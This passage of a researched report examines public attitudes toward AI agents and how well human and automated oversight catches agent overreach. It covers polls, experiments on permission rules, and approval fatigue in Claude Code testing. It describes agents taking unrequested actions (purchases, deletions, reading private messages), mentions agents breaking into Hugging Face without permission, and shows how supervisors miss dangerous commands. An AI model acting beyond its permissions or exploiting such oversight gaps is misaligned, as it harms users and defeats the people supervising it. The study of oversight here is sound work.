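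Solove gave a practical reason for resignation. Thousands of organisations collect personal data and combine it over many years, so nobody could read every privacy policy or learn enough to judge each disclosure. The choices that companies and legislators offer therefore give people less control than they seem to.

Complacency and resignation have different remedies. Warnings might help people who underestimate a danger. For people who already know about it and see no way out, another warning may only confirm that they are powerless, and a simple way to refuse would help them more. In Shelton and colleagues' survey, 54 per cent thought it would be difficult to find tools that made them more private online. In WFDD's *Most Americans' Behavior Unchanged After Snowden Revelations, Study Finds*, Mary Madden, who worked on the survey, told a radio interviewer that some people felt they lacked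 the expertise or time to use stronger tools, while others worried about looking suspicious.

### How people stop watching reliable machines

Pilots and plant operators often supervise automatic systems that seldom fail. As a system proves reliable, they tend to pay less attention to it, and then they may miss a failure when it happens. Researchers call this automation complacency.

Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues demonstrated the effect in 1993 with a simulated flight. Participants steered the aircraft, managed its fuel and supervised an automatic system meant to detect engine faults. They noticed about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied.

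Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed and found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. They found a similar pattern in automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid did not flag it, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

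When an agent becomes more reliable, more of its errors can get past its supervisor, because the supervisor checks it less carefully. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful mistakes in 10,000 actions and its supervisor catches 90, leaving 10. A better version makes only 20 mistakes in the same number of actions, but the supervisor has begun to trust it and catches only 6, leaving 14. If the new version made only 5 mistakes, it would be safer than the old one even with no supervisor. Paying less attention to an improved agent is often sensible, because the supervisor can use that attention elsewhere, but it becomes complacency when attention falls further than the risk does.

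The calculation also treats every mistake as equally harmful. A speaker at a talk hosted by NASA argued that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. An operator who has done little for months may no longer know what the system is doing when they suddenly have to take over. The speaker thought that making it easier to see how the automation works could reduce these problems.

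Automation complacency is a lapse of attention, not a lack of concern. A pilot can know that autopilots fail and still not notice when one does. Similarly, a survey may show that users are worried about AI agents without measuring whether they would notice a harmful action, especially now that many users rely on automatic approval.

### Voters who expect extinction and rank AI low

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and did not name AI as a top-two issue.

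Those figures leave about 2 per cent who expected extinction and also put AI in their top two. So roughly 7 per cent of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with 5 to 6 per cent of everyone else. The numbers are too small and rounded to distinguish the two shares. Believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters treated it as a leading issue.

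The headline's "don't care" goes too far, since a voter who put AI third on a long list would count as not ranking it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs thought the danger remained theoretical for people who had not felt its effects. As evidence, they noted that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, with the exceptions of software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make AI a priority for more voters.

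People have also started to let AI act for them while they still have doubts about it. The consulting and accounting firm EY surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets, and its *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) reported that in the previous six months 16 per cent had used AI that acts without human intervention. In the same survey, 66 per cent worried about AI systems being hacked or breached.

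The 16 per cent figure covers several kinds of technology. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) reported that 10 per cent of respondents had used an AI agent to buy products, 11 per cent had let AI refill shopping carts and make purchases, 11 per cent had let it carry out banking tasks, and 9 per cent had ridden in a self-driving vehicle. Some of the automatic refills may have been ordinary repeat orders that left an AI system nothing to decide. EY also weighted every market equally, so Ireland counted as much as India, and the 16 per cent figure does not estimate the share of all people across the surveyed countries.

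EY sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a reason to present delegation as widespread and inevitable. It wrote that AI was moving "from advice to authority" and urged business leaders to prepare, but about five in six people in the same data had not reported using autonomous AI. EY also did not show that the people who worried about hacking were the ones who delegated tasks.

People seemed to distinguish between tasks, too. While 36 per cent would prefer AI to redeem loyalty offers or discounts automatically, only 14 per cent wanted it to make investment decisions on its own. This is some evidence against indiscriminate complacency, although people who are careful about large decisions can still miss the combined effect of many small ones.

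### Why people who worry do so little

One person's refusal to use an agent has almost no effect on whether AI causes a catastrophe. Someone who is very worried about extinction can therefore sensibly use an agent that saves them two hours a week, much as someone who worries about climate change may still drive to work. Such a person would probably support rules that bind everyone, and many people do. In EY's survey, 75 per cent wanted stronger rules for how organisations use AI, and in the Rutgers survey, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favoured strict regulation.

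Resignation explains the use of agents better than it explains AI's low ranking in The Argument's poll. Voters give up nothing by naming AI as a top issue, and they might be expected to rank an issue highly if it needs government action. Resignation could still explain the low ranking if voters think governments cannot control AI either. Pollsters could test this by asking voters whether they would rank AI higher if a workable policy were available.

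Voters may also not fully believe their own answers. Preibusch warned that people who answer privacy surveys have little commitment to what they say, and people may be even less committed to an answer about human extinction, because no everyday decision depends on it. Some may answer "likely" to express unease about AI, or may be thinking of a date centuries away. Researchers could test how stable the belief is by asking for a probability and a date, then asking again a few weeks later.

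Simple complacency remains possible. People may sincerely believe the risk is high but rarely think about it, because nothing in their daily lives reminds them of it. If so, a vivid incident should raise AI's ranking quickly, but the response to Snowden suggests interest could fade within weeks.

Low concern is complacent only if the risk warrants more, and a poll cannot measure that risk. If there is a substantial chance of an AI catastrophe in the next few decades, most of the 94 per cent of voters who did not put AI in their top two issues are probably giving it too little weight. If the chance is negligible, their ranking was reasonable and the 27 per cent who called extinction likely were mistaken.

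## Which features of agents alarm people and which reassure them

A general question about whether AI is dangerous cannot show which features of an AI agent worry people. An agent that books a flight and one that rules on parole differ in how much is at stake, whether anyone can reverse the outcome, and whether the person affected agreed to it. Someone who accepts the first agent and objects to the second could be reacting to any of these differences.

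Researchers study individual features with surveys and experiments. A survey might ask people whether an agent should check with its user before it sends an email. It can reach thousands of people, but it records only what they believe matters to them. In an experiment, two groups read about the same agent with one detail changed, and researchers compare their reactions. This gives better evidence of what causes alarm, although the agent is often invented and nobody depends on it.

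### Acting without approval

Fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI have the final say, with nobody overseeing it, on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 per cent wanted to keep AI out of it altogether. These figures come from the latest round of the National AI Opinion Monitor, for which Rutgers surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026.

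For hiring, 34 per cent of people would let AI assist as long as it did not make the final decision, and 26 per cent would for parole. Assistance was much more popular than letting AI decide, and high stakes cannot explain the difference, because a job applicant has just as much to lose either way. Among people who would accept any role for AI in hiring, more than three-quarters wanted a human to make the final decision. But having a human decide was not enough to reassure about half of the whole sample.

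People may also have assumed that an unsupervised system would make more mistakes. If so, they were objecting partly to errors, and might change their minds if AI proved more accurate than human officials. A survey could separate objections to errors from objections to the lack of supervision by telling respondents that AI and human officials are equally accurate.

The wish for human control extends well beyond these decisions. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. About eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, while only about half said the same about promoting innovation. However, one person may take "human control" to mean approving every message an agent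 sends, while another may only want engineers to be able to switch it off.

### Irreversible actions

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. After each task the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions. These are their average answers to three of them:

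| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

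The students trusted the agent least with the email, and they wanted it to ask first far more than on any other task. All 20 said the riskiest part was the lack of a confirmation step, and 18 wanted to see the message before it went out. They mainly wanted one check at the moment of sending, and did not think the email needed significantly more supervision than the other tasks.

The agent's task was to write and send the email, so sending it was not strictly overreach. One student who had explicitly told the agent to send the message still thought it should have waited for human review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which users accept that the agent did the job well but regret that it acted without asking.

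They suggested that trust fell because the action was irreversible and visible to someone else, but the study cannot separate these two features. The agent also sent the email without a preview, and the students may have been reacting mainly to that. It did the task less well too, which could explain some of the fall in trust. The researchers had also classified the submission check as irreversible, but in that task the agent only identified the right file and left the student to hand it in.

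A better experiment would vary reversibility and visibility to others independently. In one version, an agent could permanently delete a private note. In another, it could post a public comment that the user can remove. The experiment would also need a more varied group than 20 computer science students. The students used a test email account and invented documents, so a badly written message would have had no consequences for them.

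Reversible actions could also cause unease if the agent did not mention them. When it planned the schedule, it saved a file that nobody had asked for. The file was easy to delete, but eight students were surprised to find it. A short notice would probably have dealt with this complaint, whereas for the email most of the students wanted a chance to stop the agent first.

### High stakes for a person

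The submission check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, because a mistake could lead a student to hand in the wrong version of a graded assignment. Even so, the students trusted the agent about as much as they did on the low-stakes tasks, and they wanted it to ask first less than on any other task. They could check its answer before acting on it.

A larger survey also found that people may welcome AI when the stakes are high. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 US adults about chatbots and robots that notice people's emotions or difficulties and respond to them. Participants read about four services and rated whether they would seek out each one. The most popular, which the researchers had classified as high-stakes, was an agent that alerts its user when an elderly parent falls. The least popular was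 a low-stakes service that notices when someone is overwhelmed with work and suggests a break.

The fall alert leaves the important decision to a person, who can phone the parent or call an ambulance. Its benefit is also obvious, whereas many people may be irritated by a machine telling them to take a break. Mathur and colleagues changed the setting, the stakes and the agent's job together, so their results cannot isolate the effect of stakes, but they are evidence against the idea that high stakes alone put people off.

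Stakes seem to matter more when AI makes the decision. People in the EY and German surveys, for instance, were wary of letting AI choose investments or medical treatment. The Rutgers survey covered only serious decisions, so it doesn't show whether people would be equally reluctant to let AI make trivial ones.

### Exposure people did not choose

People who dislike agents can choose not to use one, but they cannot easily avoid a tax office that uses one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) studied reactions to this kind of delegation with a factorial survey, an experiment that randomly varies parts of a written scenario. About 1,200 UK adults each read three scenarios, one each about taxes, welfare benefits and the risk of releasing a defendant on bail.

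Each scenario had five versions. In one, human officials did the work. In another, AI did it and brought clear benefits. The other three described the same benefits but each added a different warning: that the government would lose the human expertise it needed to manage without AI, that people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions effectively, or that the AI's workings were opaque and raised privacy concerns.

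Reading about AI's benefits raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made them feel less in control. Agreement that the country was losing control over important decisions, or that anonymous forces were making them, rose from 4.14 to about 4.50 on a seven-point scale. Someone may expect AI to help the government make good decisions and still feel that ordinary people have less influence over those decisions.

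The warnings had much larger effects. Each of the three raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level for human officials. About two-thirds of those who read a warning wanted the government to use less AI. The warning about lost expertise also provides some evidence on irreversibility, because it described a government that could not easily return to human staff.

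Some of this effect may come from how Wuttke and colleagues designed the survey. People who have just read that nobody can effectively challenge an AI's decision will naturally agree that they are losing control. Human officials can also be opaque and hard to challenge, but no version of the survey warned respondents about this. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike these problems, but not that they dislike them more in AI than in human officials.

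The scenarios also gave people no option to choose a human official instead, so exposure to the agent was unavoidable in every version, and the effect of that lack of choice was not tested. Researchers could test it by describing the same tax agent to two groups and telling only one group that they could opt out.

People also want to know when AI is judging them. In the Rutgers survey, 76 per cent said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and similar shares wanted disclosure from companies and schools. Fewer than 6 per cent disagreed with any of these requirements. Disclosure would give applicants little actual control if every employer used the same kind of system, but they would at least know what to question.

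Agents can also affect people who never deal with one. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own, and imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. Using AI is not always a free choice either. In the Rutgers survey, 31 per cent of employed adults said their job required it.

### Supporting agents for other people

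Mathur and colleagues found that people were more positive about others using agents than about using agents themselves. Participants rated to what extent they would seek out each service and how glad they would be that it existed for others who wanted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for others' use was higher by 0.20 on average (0.8 of a point on the original five-point scale). The agent was a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a robot that a person operated remotely, and the gap appeared in all 12 combinations of service and agent, ranging from 0.14 to 0.23.

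This gap may have causes other than fear. Someone whose parents are young and healthy doesn't need a fall alert but can still be glad that others have one. Participants also rated how strongly they would avoid each service, which is a better measure of rejection. People who said they knew more about AI were less inclined to avoid the services and more willing to seek them out. The quarter with the highest self-rated knowledge averaged 0.24 on avoidance, compared with 0.44 for the lowest quarter.

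The question about others also referred to people who wanted the service, so their use was voluntary. A participant could be happy for a neighbour to install a fall alert but object if the neighbour's agent recorded visitors. The gap shows that participants tolerate other people's choices, but it is poor evidence that they accept being exposed to the agents others choose.

### Access to private data

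Before they used OpenClaw, 15 of the 20 students were concerned about security and unintended actions, 14 about the privacy of their files or accounts, and 13 about accuracy. While looking for the payment deadline, the agent had access to a folder of mixed documents, and several students were uneasy that it had read financial papers unrelated to the question. Students' trust on that task was still among the highest in the study, at 3.90.

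The concern may have been mild because the documents were invented. At the end of the session, the students averaged 3.85 out of 5 when asked whether they would hesitate to use the agent with their real accounts. The question does not distinguish hesitation about what the agent could read from hesitation about what it could do.

The British experiment has a similar problem, because participants who were warned about privacy were also told that the AI's workings were opaque. Mathur and colleagues told all their participants to assume that the agents would store and process data from interactions, which ruled out a comparison with agents that did not keep data. The least wanted of their 12 combinations was the work-break service delivered by a remotely operated robot, possibly because people did not like the idea of a stranger watching them work. If so, putting a human in charge can cause alarm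 when it means that another person sees private information.

There is less direct evidence on agents than the public debate about privacy might suggest. Simple questions about privacy may also be misleading, because Brandimarte and colleagues found that feeling in control can lead people to disclose more.

### Apparent autonomy and sentience

An agent can seem to have a will of its own, or even feelings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 2,702 US adults that tested which of these impressions makes people feel threatened. Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

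In the autonomous version, Corion can turn itself on at any time, and it once abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat after a breeze cooled the room. In the version without autonomy, it stays off until someone turns it on. The sentient version enjoys the breeze, while the version without sentience feels nothing. Participants then rated how harmful they thought robots and AI were in general, and how strongly they supported banning certain advanced forms of AI.

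The table shows each effect size as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The values for the last two experiments were converted from Pauketat and colleagues' published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
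|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | No clear effect | Not varied | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Not varied | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Autonomy increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, but the effect was small, and smallest in the largest experiment. With a *d* of 0.11, a randomly chosen person who read about an autonomous Corion would give a higher harm rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. With a *d* of 0.28, this would happen about 58 per cent of the time.

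These small effects do not show that people would be unconcerned about an autonomous agent in their own lives. Corion did nothing dangerous, and the questions asked about AI in general. Reading one paragraph about an imaginary assistant is unlikely to change someone's view of a whole technology much. The lack of effect on bans has a similar explanation, since one of the proposals was to ban AI-enhanced humans, which has little to do with an assistant that turns itself on.

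Sentience had less consistent effects. It increased perceived harm in the second experiment, but not in the third or fourth, which stated separately whether Corion was autonomous. People may assume that a machine with feelings also acts on its own. In the second experiment, reading that Corion was sentient made people think it was much more autonomous (*d* = 1.64), although the text described only its senses and feelings. This perceived autonomy could have caused the alarm that seemed to come from sentience. Pauketat and colleagues also considered that news coverage of AI might have changed by the third experiment, which took place after the release of ChatGPT.

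Sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did in the overall analysis, with average effects of 0.90 and 0.70. Those averages combine perceived harm with very different reactions, such as whether people thought Corion had a mind and whether they thought AI deserved respect. Sentience had large effects on how people saw Corion's mind, so its higher average does not mean it frightened people more.

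A developer who wants an agent to seem less threatening might therefore gain more by making it wait for instructions than by making it less emotional, though this would reduce the risk only if the agent actually waited.

### Misuse by other people

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked US adults in September 2026 which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were chosen by 52 per cent and autonomous agents by 33 per cent, while 12 per cent gave no opinion and 2 per cent volunteered that neither would harm humanity. Misuse by humans was still the more common fear about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a well-publicised case of agents acting without permission.

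More than a third of Americans may fear autonomous agents, because the question allowed only one answer, even from people who were very worried about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 per cent were also very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

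People have long experience of fraudsters and hostile governments, and can easily imagine how either would use a powerful agent. They have much less experience of agents that pursue their own aims. Misuse may therefore seem more likely to them than misalignment, even if they think misalignment would be more catastrophic. Respondents reported only which of the two concerned them more, so their answers don't distinguish likelihood from severity.

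The two dangers also overlap. If a criminal sets an agent to defraud pensioners and the agent then hacks a hospital to find more victims, a respondent could reasonably classify the case as either danger. Many people would also blame a company that deploys a poorly tested agent more than the agent itself, even if the company meant no harm.

Fear of misuse depends heavily on trust in those who control AI, and that trust is low. In the same poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Of those polled, 86 per cent supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. This suggests that many people would find outside checks more reassuring than a company's promises, although the poll did not test whether such checks would make them more willing to use agents or to accept other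 people using them.

### What people say and what they do

Nearly all of this evidence is stated preferences. The available figures on behaviour mostly concern AI tools in general, and they show that worry does not keep people from using these tools. In the Rutgers survey, 72 per cent of Americans had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. Half of all respondents said they were worried about AI, as did 48 per cent of daily users.

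Daily users were more confident that they understood AI, but hardly better informed about it. Among them, 82 per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of all respondents. When Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49 per cent right and the whole sample got 48 per cent. Someone guessing between "accurate" and "inaccurate" would get about 50 per cent right. Familiarity may therefore make AI seem like a better-known risk without teaching people much more about it.

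CBS News (2026) and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,500 US adults in March and found that people who would not want AI to handle their own finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use for military analysis. This could reflect a general attitude to AI more than a judgment about each use.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), a study in Milan, came closer to measuring how people delegate. Its 56 participants came from a technical university, and most studied computer science. They watched seven short videos. After each one, they read what they believed was an AI system's answer to a question about the video and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then chose whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result,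 or delegate fully.

In 59 per cent of the 392 cases, participants chose to check, and in only 12 per cent did they delegate fully. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing more delegation were about 15 times as high. Yet 37 of the 64 cases with the highest possible trust rating ended in a choice to check, which suggests that many people want oversight of a system they already trust.

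Chiatti and colleagues also found that participants became more willing to delegate as the session went on, even after accounting for changes in trust. The odds of delegating rose by about 22 per cent with each additional task. Participants who could inspect and edit a diagram of the events in the video were much more willing to delegate, which suggests that seeing inside a system reassures people. The groups were small and uneven, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

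These were still choices about an imaginary future task, and it is easy to promise to check. The students in the OpenClaw study used a working agent, but the researchers measured their opinions of it afterwards. Eighteen of the 20 thought it riskier than an ordinary chatbot, yet none ruled out using it. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks.

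The table below gives the evidence for each feature. None of these studies had people rate agents on the full set of psychometric scales, so the last column shows the closest match in meaning rather than a result from factor analysis.

| Feature | Effect on people's reactions | Strength of the evidence | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval | Alarms many people; a human's final say reassures some | Strong for stated preference, from a large national survey; little experimental evidence | Control |
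| Irreversibility | Probably alarms, especially when others see the result | Weak: 20 students and several features changing together, with indirect support from the UK experiment | Control |
| High stakes for a person | Seem to alarm when AI decides, much less when it advises or alerts | Moderate: several surveys agree, but none isolates stakes | Dread |
| Exposure people did not choose | Probably alarms | Weak: the UK experiment described unavoidable exposure but did not vary choice | Control |
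| Access to private data | Probably alarms | Weak: small samples, and questions that combine privacy with other concerns | Trust |
| Apparent autonomy | Slightly increases perceived harm; no clear effect on support for bans | Strong for the direction, from three experiments; the effect is small | Dread |
| Apparent sentience | Inconsistent | Moderate: three experiments with different results | Unclear |
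| Misuse by other people | Concerns more people than autonomous agents do | Moderate: one national poll that made people choose | Trust |
| Opaque workings | Alarm; a diagram that people can inspect may reassure | Moderate: one large experiment on government, and a small study of delegation | Unknown risk |
| No way to challenge a decision | Alarms | Moderate: one large experiment, with no equivalent warning about human officials | Control |
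| Clear benefits | Raise trust but also the sense of lost control | Moderate: one large experiment on government | Trust |

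## Whether feeling in control means being in control

Many of the things that alarm people about AI agents concern control, and developers can offer users more of it. An approval prompt lets users allow or deny the agent's next action, and a settings page may let them forbid whole kinds of action. Users might feel more in control even if these tools stop very little, and two lines of psychological research bear on how likely that is.

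### Lottery tickets and the illusion of control

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds justify. Langer predicted that people would become overconfident about games of chance that resembled games of skill by involving competition, choice, familiarity or personal involvement. In her best-known experiment, some people picked their own lottery ticket and others received one at random. Those who had picked their ticket were twice as likely to refuse to sell it back, and they wanted $8.67 for it on average, compared with $1.96 for those who received one at random.

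Langer also varied how long people were involved with a lottery before the draw, then offered to swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Clark and Wohl (2021) recount that 64 per cent of those involved over several days kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of those involved only on the day they bought it.

However, people may refuse to exchange a lottery ticket even if they do not think it is more likely to win than another. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996), in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets*, offered students a small payment to swap one ticket for another, and fewer than half agreed. Over 90 per cent agreed to the same offer when they held pens instead. The experimenters ruled out that students overestimated their own ticket's chances. More likely, the students feared they would regret the swap if their original ticket won.

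In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested the effect of choice in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either chose a number from 1 to 6 or received one at random, then decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to bet on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. In the few cases where people who chose seemed more confident, they had already believed that some options were luckier than others. In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people, who had to estimate the odds that each of three boxes contained a dollar. About 22 per cent gave the boxes unequal odds, both among those who had chosen a box and among those who had received one at random.

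Choice alone therefore does not seem to create an illusion of control, although these experiments did not test familiarity or long involvement. Supervising an agent also differs from playing a lottery, because denying an approval prompt normally stops the action. The more likely mistake is that users overestimate how often they will notice actions they should deny.

### Adjusting a forecast by two points

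There is better evidence that a little control makes people more willing to accept an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 students on a maths test. Most could choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

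In a second experiment, with 816 people online, Dietvorst and colleagues varied the size of the adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Being able to adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles gave people very little power over the result. Even if they moved every forecast in the right direction, they could reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles only to 15.5, and the bonus was 20 cents either way. On average, they adjusted the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles.

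Here, the small amount of control helped people by persuading them to use a model that forecast better than they did. In a third experiment, participants who relied on their own forecasts had an average error of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 17.9 for those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10. But a developer could use the same technique to persuade people to accept an agent that often overreaches, by adding a few minor settings.

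The experiments measured acceptance more directly than perceived control. Someone might prefer an adjustable model to correct an obvious mistake, even if they don't think they can correct many. Dietvorst and colleagues also did not test adjustments smaller than 2 percentiles, so they could not say whether a purely symbolic control would work as well.

### Three ways to supervise an agent

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach* (Yan, 2026) measured both perceived and actual control. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions over a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and the tasks that followed. The user's requests called for 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an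 old timesheet or reading private messages.

One group had to allow or deny every action. Another used automated review, in which a second AI model checked each action and either let it run or referred it to the participant. The model let eight actions run and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach.

The remaining participants wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. If they chose "ask", they received an approval prompt each time. Five harmless actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

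| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan estimated that the rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95 per cent interval 8 to 32 points). They blocked about 15 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

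The rules did so badly mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The rules covered 245 instances of overreach, seven for each of 35 people. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 produced a prompt, and participants approved 133 of them.

Choosing "never" for everything would have blocked all the overreach, but also six of the 11 actions the user had requested. Every action involving private information was overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked anything the user had requested. Participants could not know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

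People who had written rules also approved 67 per cent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people asked to approve every action and 46 per cent among those with automated review. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected and therefore less careful, much as students disclosed more when a tick box emphasised their control over publication. The rule-writers who saw prompts were also a more permissive group, because anyone who had chosen "never" did not see one. But that selection cannot explain why the rules blocked less overreach overall, because the 39.6 per cent includes everything that "never" blocked.

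### Whether the participants were mistaken

Participants in all three groups reported high control, and Yan found that the ratings of people who wrote rules did not differ reliably from either other group's. Perceived control therefore did not reflect a 20-point difference in how much overreach people blocked. Participants rated their control before seeing a final list of the actions that had run, so they may not have noticed or remembered everything they had let through.

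These participants may still have been right to feel in control, because people may welcome some overreach. In the group that had to approve each action, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked it to, but only 21 per cent let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. A participant who approved the call because they wanted it was using their control, even though Yan's measure counts that approval as a failure to block overreach.

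Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants which actions they would want an assistant to take automatically, ask about or never take. The outcomes matched these preferences about 75 per cent of the time when people approved every action and 74 per cent with automated review. The match rate under the rules was not reliably different from that under automated review. By this measure, the designs gave people similar control, so similar ratings would be reasonable. However, the preferences came from only eight questions, and people may answer differently when an agent makes a convenient offer.

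Assignment was also only partly random, because Yan assigned the first participants at random and then recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. That group had 16 people in the original random sample, but the result was similar, with the rules blocking 25 points less overreach than approval of every action. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to identify what caused the gap. Nothing real was at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes, too short to show how people behave after weeks of prompts.

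### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, tested how well people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,053 paid professional testers thought they were taking part in a general study of coding. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

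The testers and the automated reviewer also tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, but would have caught about 16 if their failures had been independent. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. If either could have blocked a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. Adding a person to automated review would therefore have raised the share of commands blocked by less than one percentage point.

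The testers also became less careful as prompts accumulated, a pattern known as approval fatigue. They stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain all of this decline, because the people who got through many prompts may have been the quickest to click "allow" from the start. The automated reviewer did not perform worse in longer sessions.

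Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making automated review the default for many customers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Programmers might be more careful when a command could destroy a month of their work. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

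The results also omit how often automated review blocked safe commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would stop every dangerous command, but it would be useless. Gusto, a company that uses the product, found that automated review blocked something in about 10 per cent of its sessions, but that figure does not show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and the harm ratings came from an AI model.

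Automated review did much better in this test than in Yan's experiment because Claude Code's reviewer blocks the action itself, while Yan's could only ask the participant. Yan's reviewer flagged all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46 per cent of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three actions the user had requested. The type of action matters too, since a person might sensibly agree to a lounge pass but has little reason to approve a command that destroys a database.

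### Twenty dangerous commands in 10,000 prompts

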